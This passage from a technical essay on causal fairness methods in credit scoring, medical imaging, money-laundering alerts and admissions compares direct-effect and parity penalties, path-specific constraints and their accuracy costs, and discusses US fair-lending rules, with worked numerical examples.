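As λ increased, the weights on the mediators and proxies fell under both penalties. The direct-effect penalty brought them close to the weights that generated the data, so mediators counted as much as safe inputs and proxies for almost nothing. Under the parity penalty, they ended far from those values. The direct-effect penalty generally gave higher accuracy and a larger parity gap, as expected of a penalty that leaves the mediated effect in place.

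A linear approximation with two groups of equal size shows why the weights changed this way. The figures below come from that approximation, not from the experiment.

| Inputs | Weight in the data | Trained without A | Direct-effect penalty | Parity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 safe | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 mediators | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.083 |
| 2 proxies | 0 | 0.125 | 0 | −0.167 |

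The four mediators and two proxies predict A equally well, so each absorbs the same share of A's direct effect, 0.125. The propensity score also gives these six inputs equal weight, so lowering the slope on b reduces their coefficients by the same amount. At the target slope, that reduction equals the share each had absorbed.

The parity penalty lowers the weights further, until the weights on the six inputs add up to zero. The proxies then have negative weights, so an applicant would lose points for an irrelevant trait. Grabowicz and colleagues found this side effect of demographic parity in their simulation.

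### Results on income and credit data

Di Stefano and colleagues then applied the direct-effect penalty to the Adult data and to a private credit dataset. On Adult, they treated gender as the sensitive attribute and excluded race, marital status, relationship and native country from the inputs. The credit dataset contained current-account transaction data for 71,809 customers. The task was to predict who would not default, and the sensitive attribute was whether the customer was over 50.

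The credit test approved customers only if their predicted probability of repayment was above 0.85, because lenders usually accept only a small risk of default. The performance measure was precision, the share of approved customers who repaid. The table compares no penalty (λ = 0) with the strongest penalty tested (λ = 0.975).

| Data and model | Performance | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, boosted trees | Accuracy from 0.85 to 0.83 | From 0.10 to 0.06 |
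| Adult, logistic regression | Accuracy from 0.82 to 0.81 | From 0.09 to 0.07 |
| Credit, boosted trees | Precision from 0.96 to 0.89 | From 0.28 to 0.09 |
| Credit, logistic regression | Precision from 0.86 to 0.85 | From 0.05 to 0.04 |

The abstract describes the reductions in performance as small, which is reasonable for the Adult dataset. For the boosted trees on credit data, however, the share of approved customers who defaulted rose from 4% to 11%, which few lenders would consider small. Part of the rise may come from the fixed cut-off of 0.85. The penalty narrows the spread of the scores but doesn't fix their overall level, so the number of customers above the cut-off can change, and precision usually changes with it.

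The gap of 0.28 for the unconstrained boosted trees is also larger than the gap of 0.15 in recorded repayment. Plečko and Bareinboim described this problem, in which a cut-off enlarges a difference in the underlying scores. The penalty applies to the scores, so it does not directly limit the effect of A on the decisions.

Logistic regression changed little on the credit data. Di Stefano and colleagues suggest that it is too simple a model to absorb the direct effect when it has no access to A. That can't be the full explanation, because logistic regression did absorb the direct effect in their synthetic test. The credit inputs may relate to age in ways a weighted sum can't capture but trees can.

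### Weaknesses of the method

The experiments mostly measure the parity gap, but the method is supposed to remove only the direct effect. In the invented bank, a perfect result leaves a gap of 18 points, and a model with a gap of 9 points would have lost half of the legitimate effect of savings. Nobody knows the right gap for the real credit data, so the fall from 0.28 to 0.09 could be too small, too large or correct. The slope on b is better evidence. On Adult, it converged to its target on test data, and the credit results for boosted trees were similar. However, the accuracy of the target depends on the estimate of b and the assumption that no hidden cause affects both the inputs and the outcome.

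Using one score in place of all the mediators also requires the direct effect to be roughly constant among people with the same b. Suppose a city has two districts, and group 1 makes up 80% of the first and 20% of the second. The district itself has no effect on repayment, and half the residents of each group in each district rent their homes. Group 1's repayment rate is 10 percentage points lower than group 0's among renters and 10 points higher among owners. A model trained without A scores renters in the first district 6 points lower than renters in the second, and owners 6 points higher, purely because of who lives there. But b depends only on the district, so the direct effects for renters and owners cancel at each value of b. The regressions therefore give a direct effect and a slope of zero, which makes the penalty zero. Averaging over A, as in insurance, would correct the scores of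 both renters and owners.

Di Stefano and colleagues acknowledge that effects through unmeasured mediators count as direct. For example, if older customers have savings at another bank that help them repay, the algorithm stops the model from using account data to infer age and, from age, those savings.

The same happens when someone deliberately leaves a mediator out. If we exclude marital status from the Adult inputs, the part of the gender gap that passes through it counts as direct, which is appropriate if one considers that path unfair. But in Nabi and Shpitser's graph, marital status also affects people's jobs, so leaving it out creates a hidden common cause of job and income and makes the estimate of the direct effect unreliable.

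The method also needs overlap between the age groups. A customer whose current account receives a state pension must be over 50, so b is 1 and there are no younger customers to compare them with. Because age is divided at 50, a penalty on the difference between the two groups does not protect a 25-year-old from being treated worse than a 49-year-old.

### Training data and American lending law

A bank knows its customers' ages but may not know their race. For most credit other than mortgages, the Federal Reserve Board's 2003 version of the US rules generally prohibited lenders from recording characteristics such as race, except to test their own compliance. A lender without this data could not carry out step 1 of the algorithm for race.

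The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau now issues these rules. Its *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* bars lenders from considering race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction. Lenders may use age directly in a statistically sound scoring system, as long as age doesn't count against applicants aged 62 or over. An American lender could therefore legally keep part of the direct effect of age that Di Stefano and colleagues removed.

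The rules have also moved closer to a ban on direct effects alone. In April 2026, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the agency removed the "effects test", under which a neutral practice could be unlawful because of its results. A neutral criterion is now prohibited only if someone designs or applies it as a proxy, intending to favour or harm a group. A lender can drop race and let other weights absorb its effect without any such intention, and so appears to comply. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* reports that California, Massachusetts and New Jersey have stricter rules.

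Mortgage records include race, so researchers can estimate how much of the racial gap in mortgage decisions is direct. *Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026) used 89,465 applications from New York State in 2022, in which lenders turned down 17.0% of Black applicants and 9.5% of white applicants. After adjustment for neighbourhood characteristics, the gap was 7.9 percentage points. The estimated direct effect was 1.9 points (95% interval 0.1 to 3.6), and 6.1 points came through debt-to-income ratio, credit score, income and loan-to-value ratio. If these figures are right, a lender that removed the whole direct effect would still have about three quarters of the gap.

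The intervals understate the uncertainty in this split. Rajamanickam's proof assumes that applicants with a given financial profile are comparable to everyone else in their group, which is true only if no hidden cause, such as inherited wealth, affects both an applicant's finances and the lender's decision. Yet Rajamanickam argues that the method works even when such causes exist. The data also lacked credit scores, so Rajamanickam inferred them from the interest rate on approved loans and the lender's stated reason for rejecting the others. As a result, one of the mediators depends partly on the decision it is supposed to explain.

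### SPARC and conditional independence

A propensity score is hard to estimate when the input is an image with many thousands of pixels. *SPARC*, by Tian, He and colleagues, proposes a penalty for such cases and tests it mainly on chest X-rays. In their graph, sex affects the prediction through two paths. They forbid the path where sex changes the image directly, for instance through breast tissue. They accept the path where sex affects who has the disease, which then changes the image.

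The forbidden effect is provably zero if the image contains no information about sex among patients with the same true diagnosis, a condition called conditional independence. To approach this condition, the method trains two neural networks against each other. The first makes small changes to each image. The second predicts the patient's sex from the changed image and the true diagnosis. The first network's loss is lower when these predictions are uninformative and when the changed image keeps what the diagnostic model needs. A further term keeps the predictions varied, because predictions that were always wrong would reveal the patient's sex as well as correct ones.

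The table shows results for a standard image classifier before and after this treatment. The third column measures how much the prediction reveals about sex once the diagnosis is known.

| Dataset and task | Accuracy | Information about sex (× 1,000) | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, pneumonia | 85.5% to 84.3% | 10.6 to 2.3 | 6.3 to 3.5 points |
| CheXpert, pneumonia | 85.9% to 85.8% | 11.2 to 1.2 | 8.9 to 1.2 points |
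| TCGA-LUAD, stage of lung cancer | 98.5% to 97.9% | 7.2 to 1.5 | 11.9 to 6.9 points |

The small losses of accuracy on pneumonia are less impressive because the classifiers had little diagnostic skill to lose. They ranked a patient with pneumonia above one without it only about 62% to 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The third column is also sensitive to details of the training. Across the experiments in which Tian and colleagues varied one setting at a time, the CheXpert figure at the standard settings ranged from 1.5 to 3.7, still far below 11.2.

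None of these columns measures the direct effect, so Tian and colleagues also simulated data in which they could calculate it. Ordinary training gave a direct effect of 0.284 and an indirect effect of 0.182. SPARC reduced the direct effect to 0.027 and kept the indirect effect at 0.171. An older method, which hides sex from the second network without giving that network the diagnosis, reduced the direct effect to 0.038 but also cut the indirect effect to 0.061.

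The condition is stricter than necessary, as Tian and colleagues acknowledge, because it removes information about sex from the image even if the diagnostic model would never have used it. It also suits diagnosis better than lending. A disease causes changes in an X-ray, so knowing the diagnosis accounts for the legitimate differences between men's and women's images. In lending, savings help to cause repayment. In the invented bank, 86% of the older customers who repaid had savings, compared with 30% of the younger ones. Savings therefore provide information about a customer's age group even when the outcome is known, and SPARC would tend to hide them from the model although the bank accepts them as a mediator. Tian and colleagues suggest also giving the second network the accepted mediators in such cases, but in their experiments they give it only the true outcome.

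### An audit of money-laundering alerts

Banks also use machine learning to flag transactions that may involve money laundering. A direct effect of the customer's country may be deliberate here, because regulators compile lists of high-risk countries and encourage banks to take country into account. But the same indicators can lead a bank to flag many foreign students, who often have new accounts and receive money from abroad.

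Multerer, Inchingolo and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms*, measured these effects without trying to remove them. Their simulated dataset had about 5.1 million transactions, 0.1% of which were laundering. The sensitive attribute A was the country of the sending account, and the mediator was the account's activity, calculated from the number and total value of its transactions. They trained three models with and without these two features. One used boosted trees, and the other two (GIN and PNA) were graph neural networks, which learn from the network of payments between accounts.

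The table gives each model's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of laundering it catches, and its natural direct and indirect effects across 21 countries. An effect of 0.5 means 50% more alerts than the model would raise if all transactions came from the United States.

| Model | F1 without and with the two features | Median direct effect | Range of direct effects | Median indirect effect |
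|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.15 and 0.19 | −0.01 | −0.53 to 0.43 | 0.51 |
| GIN | 0.20 and 0.42 | −0.14 | −0.79 to 5.90 | −0.14 |
| PNA | 0.56 and 0.58 | 0.09 | −0.14 to 0.46 | −0.15 |

GIN gained the most from the added features and had by far the largest direct effects. Multerer and colleagues see this as a trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Three models are too few to establish such a trade-off, and PNA was the most accurate model even though it depended much less on country than GIN did.

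For France, GIN's total effect was only 0.29 because an indirect effect of −1.41 mostly offset a direct effect of 1.71. An audit of the total effect alone would have missed most of the model's reliance on the country label.

GIN's largest direct effect, 5.90, was for Saudi Arabia. In the simulated data, 0.45% of transactions from Saudi Arabia involved laundering, compared with 0.10% of those from the United States, so the model had probably learned a real pattern in its training data. That pattern is an accident of the simulation and doesn't reflect the actual countries. The size of the effect is not enough to decide whether a bank should act on such a pattern, which is the same question insurers faced with sex.

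The audit may also understate the influence of country. The dataset had no country labels, so Multerer and colleagues inferred them from the names of the banks or, when that wasn't possible, from the currency. When they changed an account's country to the United States, they left its bank and currency unchanged, so any influence through those features appears in neither the direct nor the indirect effect. If a bank responded to the audit by deleting the country label, its model would still have both features and could use them to reproduce much of the label's effect.

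## Admission by test score: the smallest correction and the price of closing each path

A fairness constraint usually makes a model less accurate on recorded data. The accuracy losses in the experiments so far reflect both the constraint and the weaknesses of each training method, such as Nabi and Shpitser's averaging over mediators. The university example is small enough that one can calculate the most accurate predictor that satisfies a given constraint, which isolates the loss due to the constraint itself.

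In the first version of the example, 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 score high. The university admits 80% of high scorers and 30% of low scorers from group 0, and 70% and 20% from group 1. The natural direct effect (NDE) is −0.10. Suppose the two groups are the same size.

### The closed-form correction

Nabi and Benkeser (2024), in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, derive a formula for the most accurate predictor whose forbidden effect is zero. With accuracy measured by mean squared error, the best unconstrained prediction f(a, m) is simply the admission rate for applicants from group a with score m. The corrected prediction is

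f\*(a, m) = f(a, m) − NDE × D(a, m) / (mean of D²).

D is the gradient of the constraint, which measures how strongly the NDE responds to a change in the prediction for each kind of applicant. Without confounders, it is

D(0, m) = −1 / P(A=0)

D(1, m) = P(m | A=0) / (P(A=1) × P(m | A=1)).

The inverse-probability-weighted estimator weights each outcome by D, so the NDE of any predictor is the average of prediction × D over all applicants. Subtracting k × D from every prediction lowers the NDE by k times the mean of D², so k = NDE / (mean of D²) brings it to zero. Any other correction with the same result would be larger in mean square, because part of it would change predictions without changing the NDE.

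In the university example, the mean of D² is 4.33, so the formula adds 0.1/4.33 = 0.023 to a prediction for each unit of D.

| Applicants | D | Best prediction | Corrected prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, high score | −2 | 0.800 | 0.754 |
| Group 0, low score | −2 | 0.300 | 0.254 |
| Group 1, high score | 3 | 0.700 | 0.769 |
| Group 1, low score | 1.33 | 0.200 | 0.231 |

The overall admission rate stays at 50%, because D averages zero. The mean squared error rises by NDE² / (mean of D²), or 0.0023. Giving everyone the prediction for group 0 is simpler, but it raises the error by 0.0050 and the admission rate to 55%.

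The formula can push a prediction below 0 or above 1. Nabi and Benkeser also solve the problem for log loss, the usual measure for classification, which keeps predictions between 0 and 1. Each correction is also proportional to f\*(1 − f\*), so predictions near 0 or 1 hardly move. This version has no direct formula for the size of the correction, so a computer tries a range of values until the forbidden effect is zero.

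With real data, everything in the formula has to be estimated. Nabi and Benkeser tested the estimated correction on simulated datasets of 100 to 1,600 records, in some cases deliberately giving the outcome model the wrong form. Even with the wrong form, the correction removed the forbidden effect in large samples when they measured that effect with the plug-in estimator. It failed with the inverse-probability-weighted estimator and, less clearly, with the triply robust one. The correction has to cancel the effect in the fitted model, including the model's errors, and the plug-in estimator measures that effect. The other two estimate the effect in the data, so their robustness to a wrong outcome model, which helps in measuring discrimination, is a drawback here.

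### Opposite effects that cancel

The corrected predictions still treat applicants with equal scores differently. Group 1 is now 1.5 percentage points ahead among high scorers and 2.3 percentage points behind among low scorers. The two differences cancel when weighted by the shares of high and low scorers in group 0: 0.6 × 0.0154 − 0.4 × 0.0231 = 0.

A bound on an average effect always allows such cancellation, but here the correction created it. The original decisions penalised every group 1 applicant by the same ten points. The formula changes predictions most where D is largest, among high scorers from group 1. They make up 40% of their group but have a weight of 60% in the NDE, so raising their predictions is the most efficient way to reduce it.

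The effect is stronger when the groups overlap less. Suppose that only 5% of group 1 scored high and nothing else changed. The corrected predictions for high and low scores would be 0.788 and 0.288 in group 0, and 0.843 and 0.205 in group 1. The NDE would be zero, but the 95% of group 1 with low scores would still have predictions 8.3 percentage points lower than group 0 applicants with the same score. The constraint would raise squared error by only 0.0006, because it would correct so few people. Nabi and Benkeser call this a "blessing of positivity violations", but they also warn that some groups bear most of the correction while others see little change.

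They suggest considering constraints that hold separately for people with different covariates. If the covariates are only confounders such as age, this would not prevent the cancellation, which occurs between high and low scorers. To prevent it, the controlled direct effect would have to be zero at every score. This is stricter because it makes the natural direct effect zero whichever group's scores supply the weights. The corrected predictor's natural direct effect is zero with group 0's scores but −0.8 points with group 1's.

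Under the stricter rule, applicants with equal scores must get equal predictions. The most accurate such predictor is the one trained without the group, which gives 0.76 for high scores and 0.24 for low ones. Its squared error is 0.0024 above the minimum, compared with 0.0023 for the closed-form correction. Allowing unequal treatment that cancels out on average therefore reduces the error by only about 0.0001 in this example.

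The correction also requires the university to know the applicant's group when it makes the decision. A low scorer from group 1 gets 0.231 but would get 0.254 if the form listed the other group, so the university fails the test in *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* for that applicant. European insurers could not use the correction for sex, and American lenders could not use it for race or sex.

With a cut-off of 0.76, the university would admit only the high scorers from group 1. Even without a cut-off, some people can be harmed when the average effect is zero. Yan and colleagues measure direct harm as the share of people who would do worse if A changed while their mediator kept its baseline value. If the university admitted people with the corrected probabilities, this share would be between 0.9% and 24%, using Yan and colleagues' bounds calculated separately for high and low scorers. An equal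 share would gain a place from the same change in A.

### Holding the mediated effect at its size in the data

Both predictors also enlarge the effect that runs through the test score, from −10 points in the original decisions to −10.4 points in the predictor trained without the group and −10.8 points under the closed-form correction. The effect grows during fitting because neither method constrains it and a larger effect recovers some of the lost accuracy.

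Plečko and Bareinboim's definition in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* rules this out. The user chooses which of the direct, indirect and spurious effects to remove. The predictor must set those effects to zero and keep each of the others the same size as in the recorded outcomes. The chosen predictor is the most accurate one that meets these conditions.

If the university removes only the direct effect, the result is 0.75 for high scores and 0.25 for low scores in both groups. Averaging over the group, as Lindholm and colleagues do, gives the same values.

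| Predictor | Direct effect at high and low scores | Mediated effect | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | −10 and −10 points | −10 points | 0 |
| Closed-form correction | +1.5 and −2.3 points | −10.8 points | 0.0023 |
| Trained without the group | 0 and 0 | −10.4 points | 0.0024 |
| Direct effect removed, mediated effect held | 0 and 0 | −10 points | 0.0025 |

Holding the mediated effect fixed prevents cancellation here only because group and score don't interact. In the second version of the example, the university admits 80% of high scorers from both groups, but 30% of low scorers from group 0 and 10% from group 1. Under Plečko and Bareinboim's definition, the predictions for high and low scorers become 0.76 and 0.26 in group 0, and 0.84 and 0.14 in group 1. The NDE is zero and the mediated effect is unchanged. But the predictions now favour group 1 by eight points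 among high scorers, whom the university had treated equally, and group 0 by twelve points among low scorers. When group and score interact, no predictor can have a zero direct effect everywhere and also preserve each group's response to the score, as Edström and colleagues proved.

The argument for holding the mediated effect fixed is that a university that accepts test scores as a reason for a gap between groups has accepted only the gap those scores produce, and that any increase comes from using the score as a clue to group membership. However, the constraint also forbids a decrease. If past admissions officers gave the test too much weight, giving it less would violate the constraint, even though the gap would shrink. Di Stefano and colleagues' penalty for credit scoring avoids this problem by setting only an upper limit.

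### The price of each path

In the linear example from insurance pricing, prediction error grows as more paths are closed. A is 0 or 1 with equal probability, M = 2A + noise and Y = 2A + M + noise, where the noise in M has variance 1. The last column shows the increase in mean squared error over the unconstrained predictor.

| Predictor | Formula | Gap between groups | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
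| Unconstrained | 2A + M | 4 | 0 |
| A deleted | 0.5 + 1.5M | 3 | 0.5 |
| Only the direct effect removed | 1 + M | 2 | 1 |
| Only the mediated effect removed | 1 + 2A | 2 | 2 |
| Both removed | 2 | 0 | 5 |

Deleting A increases prediction error half as much as properly removing the direct effect, because the weight on M absorbs part of the direct effect, which still helps prediction. Proper removal adds another 0.5 because it keeps the mediated effect at its original size.

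Closing both paths also adds more error than removing the total effect. The predictor 2 + M − 2A has a gap of zero and adds an error of 4, compared with 5 for closing both paths. It is counterfactually fair because it uses only the noise in M, like the version of Kusner and colleagues' method that predicts from error terms. But its direct effect is −2, which offsets a mediated effect of +2. At the same M, someone in group 1 gets a prediction two units lower than someone in group 0.

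Plečko and Bareinboim use the same equations but leave out the constant term, which makes the constraints seem to add more error. Without a constant, removing the direct effect leaves the prediction M, which is one unit too low on average, and the added error is 2 instead of 1. With both effects removed, the prediction is 0 and the added error is 9. Their formula gives 7 because it treats A and M as independent when computing the average of their product.

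An effect's path-specific excess loss is the increase in error from removing it in addition to any effects already removed. It depends on the order of removal. Removing the direct effect first adds 1 to the error, and then removing the mediated effect adds 4. In the opposite order, removing the mediated effect adds 2 and then removing the direct effect adds 3. The second removal adds more because it moves each group's predictions further in the same direction, and squared error grows faster than the distance moved.

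Plečko and Bareinboim get a single figure for each effect by averaging the loss of accuracy over all possible orders of removal. This is equivalent to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint loss. Here the average loss is 2 for the direct effect and 3 for the mediated one. They then divide the reduction in the gap by the average loss to get the causal fairness-utility ratio. Each removal reduces the gap by 2, so the ratio is 1 for the direct effect and 0.67 for the mediated effect. (They count a reduction as negative, so their ratios have the opposite sign.) Removing the direct effect therefore closes more of the gap per unit of accuracy lost.

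Removing an effect can also widen the gap. If the direct effect in this example were −2, it would offset the mediated effect and the original gap would be zero. Removing only the direct effect would open a gap of 2 at a cost of 1. Removing the mediated effect as well would close the gap at no further cost.

### Training the constrained models

In realistic models there is rarely a simple formula, so Plečko and Bareinboim train neural networks with a penalty:

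Loss = prediction loss + λ × sum of (effect in the model − target)²

The target is zero for an effect they want to remove and the value in the recorded data for the others. A small λ may leave the constraints unmet, while a large one sacrifices accuracy unnecessarily. They look for a suitable value by repeatedly halving an interval:

1. Train a network with λ at the midpoint of the interval.
2. Estimate the network's causal effects on held-out data.
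3. Test whether any effect differs significantly from its target.
4. If one does, continue with the upper half of the interval. Otherwise, continue with the lower half.

This search is weak because it treats the absence of a significant difference as success. If the held-out data can only reveal direct effects larger than two percentage points, a model with a one-point effect will usually pass. The search will then try a smaller λ, which may let the effect grow. Having less data can therefore leave a developer with a weaker constraint.

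The amount of computation also grows quickly. Three effects require eight models, one for each combination of effects to remove, and ten separate paths would require 1,024.

### Results for salaries, reoffending and credit

Plečko and Bareinboim applied this method to three datasets. The first contains salary data that the US Census Bureau collected in 2018, with gender as A, and marital and family status, education and work as mediators. The second is the COMPAS data, with race as A, and the third is a set of credit-card records, with gender as A. For salaries, they measured the loss in predictive performance as the increase in root mean squared error on a logarithmic scale. For the other two, they measured it as the fall in the probability that the model ranks someone who reoffends or defaults above someone who doesn't.

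The ranges for salaries and COMPAS cover different orders of removal and come from Plečko and Bareinboim's technical report of May 2024.

| Data and effect removed | Cost | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries, direct | −0.01 to 0.02 | Falls by 0.20 |
| Salaries, mediated | 0.06 to 0.07 | Falls by about 0.15 |
| Salaries, spurious | 0.02 to 0.03 | Widens by 0.06 to 0.07 |
| COMPAS, direct | −0.04 to 0 | Widens by 1 point |
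| COMPAS, mediated | 0.09 to 0.15 | Falls by 5 points |
| COMPAS, spurious | 0.03 to 0.09 | Falls by 3 points |
| Credit, direct | About 0 | About 0 |
| Credit, mediated | About 0.05 | Falls by about 1.5 points |

The clearest result is for salaries, where removing the direct effect of gender reduces the gap in predictions by roughly 20% of salary with hardly any loss of accuracy. In the COMPAS and credit data, the direct effect was already close to zero, so removing it has little effect on accuracy or fairness. In all three cases, removing the mediated effect reduces accuracy the most, because the mediators carry much of the information about individuals as well as groups.

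Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that fairness and accuracy are "almost always in tension". This seems right for the mediated effect, but their figures for the direct effect alone are closer to the findings of researchers such as Rodolfa and colleagues, who consider the trade-off negligible in practice.

The two sides also often use different definitions of fairness. Many of those who find no trade-off require equal error rates, which a perfect predictor satisfies because it makes no errors. A rule against direct effects can exclude even a perfect predictor, because if A directly affects the recorded outcome, a model that reproduces that outcome exactly has the same direct effect.

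The fairness-utility ratio compares the fairness gained by closing a path with the utility lost, but it doesn't show whether the path is discriminatory. In Plečko and Bareinboim's invented scenarios, a government team removes the direct effect on salaries after finding that this greatly reduces the gap with little loss of utility. A bank keeps the mediated effect because the mediators reflect customers' spending behaviour. For COMPAS, the team proposes removing the direct and spurious effects but keeping the mediated one. But the hypothetical court in Plečko and Bareinboim's earlier work, using the same data, accepted only the spurious effect. The ratio could help a court compare these policies, but the court would still need another reason to prefer one.

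### When the recorded outcome is biased

All these losses in accuracy are measured against recorded outcomes, which in the university example are the decisions that penalised group 1 by ten points. Suppose the penalty was pure prejudice and everyone should have been admitted at group 0's rates, 80% for high scores and 30% for low ones. The table shows each predictor's mean squared difference from the recorded rates and from the rates without the penalty.

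| Predictor | Difference from recorded rates | Difference from rates without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0 | 0.0050 |
| Closed-form correction | 0.0023 | 0.0027 |
| Trained without the group | 0.0024 | 0.0026 |
| Direct effect removed, mediated effect held | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Everyone treated as group 0 | 0.0050 | 0 |

The ranking reverses completely. Of all the constrained predictors, the closed-form correction stays closest to the recorded decisions, so it also keeps the most of the prejudice in those decisions. This supports Edström and colleagues' view that a fair model should predict a biased outcome less accurately, and that this loss can even be good.

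The second column depends on which admission rates are correct. If the officers had been too generous to group 0 instead, the correct rates would be 70% and 20% for everyone. Treating everyone as group 0 would then be the worst choice, with a difference of 0.0100. If the ten points reflected something relevant that the records omit, such as the quality of an essay, the recorded rates would be correct and the first column would show a real loss.

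*ABCFair* (2024) reports an experiment on a school performance dataset that has both biased and unbiased labels. The researchers trained several fairness methods on the biased labels. Greater fairness came with lower accuracy when they tested the models on biased labels, but with higher accuracy when they tested the same models on unbiased labels. Methods with a better trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones, the same reversal as in the university example. This is strong evidence that the usual test can mislead, but it comes from one dataset, and few others have both kinds of label.

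There is also a theoretical argument that a constraint can correct for biased data. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) consider training data that misrepresent a disadvantaged group, for example by including too few of its successful members. They ask whether a learning algorithm under a fairness constraint can still find the classifier that is most accurate on the true data. One such constraint is equal opportunity, which requires the classifier to accept the same share of people with a positive outcome in each group.

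In an invented example, group 0 makes up 80% of applicants and group 1 makes up 20%. Half of each group is well prepared. In truth, 90% of well-prepared applicants and 10% of the others would succeed. But the records wrongly list 60% of group 1's successes as failures, so only 36% of its well-prepared applicants are recorded as successes. A classifier that maximises recorded accuracy rejects all of group 1 and accepts only the well-prepared members of group 0. Its decisions match 88% of recorded outcomes but only 82% of true outcomes.

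Equal opportunity rules this classifier out because it accepts 90% of recorded successes in group 0 and none in group 1. The best classifier that satisfies the constraint accepts well-prepared applicants from both groups. Its recorded accuracy is lower, about 85%, but its true accuracy is 90%. The constraint works because the false failures are random among group 1's successes, so the remaining recorded successes are still representative.

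*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) extends the result to arbitrary data distributions and types of classifier. It assumes that the most accurate classifier on the true data is already fair and robust, and it sets conditions on the amount of bias. The fairness assumption limits what the theorem can settle in practice, because someone who thinks the groups really differ in a way that the fairness rule forbids will reject that assumption.

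These theorems concern equal opportunity, so they don't prove that removing a direct effect has the same benefit. The university example suggests a similar condition, that group membership has no direct effect on the right decisions. Even then, removing the direct effect would not correct a biased test, just as it would not correct a faulty pulse oximeter.

A university could train its model on an outcome less affected by its officers' prejudice, such as graduation, but it would have this outcome only for the students it admitted. If the officers had required stronger essays from group 1, admitted students from that group might graduate more often than admitted group 0 students with the same test scores. A model trained on graduation could then learn a direct effect in favor of group 1.

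## Simulated college admissions: when blocking a mediated path produces a lottery

A college usually cares more about how many of its students will graduate and how diverse the class will be than about reproducing its officers' past decisions. One can therefore measure how much a fairness rule reduces graduates and diversity, instead of how much it increases prediction error. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) did this with 100,000 simulated applicants in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*. Under several causal fairness rules, the college ended up with fewer graduates and a less diverse class than it could have had, and the strictest rules turned admission into a lottery.

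### The simulated college

A third of the applicants belong to group 1, which stands for a race underrepresented in higher education. Race affects educational opportunity, which affects both preparation for college and the test score. Preparation also affects the score. The college sees only race and test score and can admit half the applicants.

Opportunity averages 1 in group 0 and 0 in group 1, and preparation is opportunity plus noise. The test score is

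50 + 4 × opportunity + 4 × preparation + opportunity × preparation + noise,

which averages 60 in group 0 and 51 in group 1. The chance of graduating depends only on preparation and on whether the college admits the applicant.

The value of admitting someone, which economists call utility, is

probability of graduating if admitted + λ if the applicant is in group 1.

The constant λ, which is zero or more, is the weight on diversity. At λ = 0.25, the value used in the simulation, a group 1 applicant with a 50% chance of graduating is worth as much as a group 0 applicant with a 75% chance.

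A policy is Pareto dominated if there is another feasible policy that every decision-maker considers at least as good and at least one considers better. It is strongly dominated if they all prefer the same alternative. The decision-makers here are everyone whose utility has this form, from those who care only about graduation (λ = 0) to those who care mostly about diversity.

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that any policy that is not dominated has one cut-off for each group. Decision-makers may disagree about how to compare applicants from different groups, but they all rank applicants within a group the same way. If a policy rejects a stronger applicant and admits a weaker one from the same group, swapping them adds expected graduates without changing diversity.

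### Why everyone gets the same chance

Counterfactual fairness rules out all of race's influence. Let d(a, t) be the probability of admission for an applicant from group a with score t. The rule requires

d(a, t) = Σ d(a′, t′) × P(T(a′) = t′ | A = a, T = t).

The sum runs over the scores t′ that the applicant might have had in the other group, a′. If each of those scores is possible, the proof takes four steps:

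1. Find the applicant with the highest chance of admission. Suppose they are in group 0.
2. By the rule, their chance equals an average of the chances of group 1 applicants, weighted by the scores they might have had in group 1.
3. An average can equal the maximum only if everything in it does. Every group 1 applicant therefore has the highest chance too.
4. The chance of any other group 0 applicant is also an average over group 1, where all the chances are equal. Everyone therefore has the same chance, which is 50% if the college fills its places.

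The university example, with only high and low scores, shows how the rule weakens the test's influence. Suppose that 60% of group 0's high scorers and 10% of its low scorers would have scored high in group 1, while 90% of group 1's high scorers and 40% of its low scorers would have scored high in group 0. If the university admits all high scorers and no low scorers from group 1, the rule sets the admission chances in group 0 at 60% for high scorers and 10% for low scorers. Applying the rule to group 1 using those chances then gives 55% and 30%, instead of the 100% and 0% we started with. The difference between high and low scorers has fallen from 100 points to 25 and would keep shrinking if we repeated the calculation, so the rule can hold for both groups only if high and low scorers have the same chance of admission.

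Nilforoshan and colleagues report that blocking only the path from race through opportunity to the test score produces the same lottery. A college might choose this rule if it considers the test biased but accepts differences in preparation. By their definition, however, the college would still see the applicant's actual race, because the direct arrow is not on the blocked path. Averaging within each group would then give all its members the same chance of admission, but the chances could differ between the two groups. Their proof changes the recorded race as well as the score, which in effect blocks the direct path too, but on either reading the score does not affect admission.

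### Uncertain counterfactual scores

The lottery depends on the rule holding separately for every combination of race and score, and on race affecting the score by an unpredictable amount. If the college also knew something that race doesn't affect, such as age in Nilforoshan and colleagues' example, it could admit people by that but still not by score.

The second condition fails if being in group 0 instead of group 1 would raise everyone's score by the same number of points. The college could then satisfy the rule by setting group 0's cut-off higher by that number. Kusner and colleagues rely on such a fixed relationship when they predict from error terms, because it lets the analyst recover the error term from race and score. The condition also fails under any other fixed conversion between the scores an applicant would have in each group, such as one that preserves their rank within the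 group.

In the simulation, the uncertainty comes entirely from the product of opportunity and preparation in the score equation. Without that term, changing an applicant from group 1 to group 0 would add exactly 8 points. With it, the change adds 9 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 2 points. That is fairly small compared with the standard deviation of scores in group 1, which is over 11 points, but it is enough to rule out any use of the test.

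The rule produces a lottery because it requires exact equality. If the college instead admitted the top half of each group, with cut-offs about 9 points apart, the simulation's equations imply that only 3% to 4% of applicants would get a different decision had their race been different. A rule that allowed these differences would not require a lottery.

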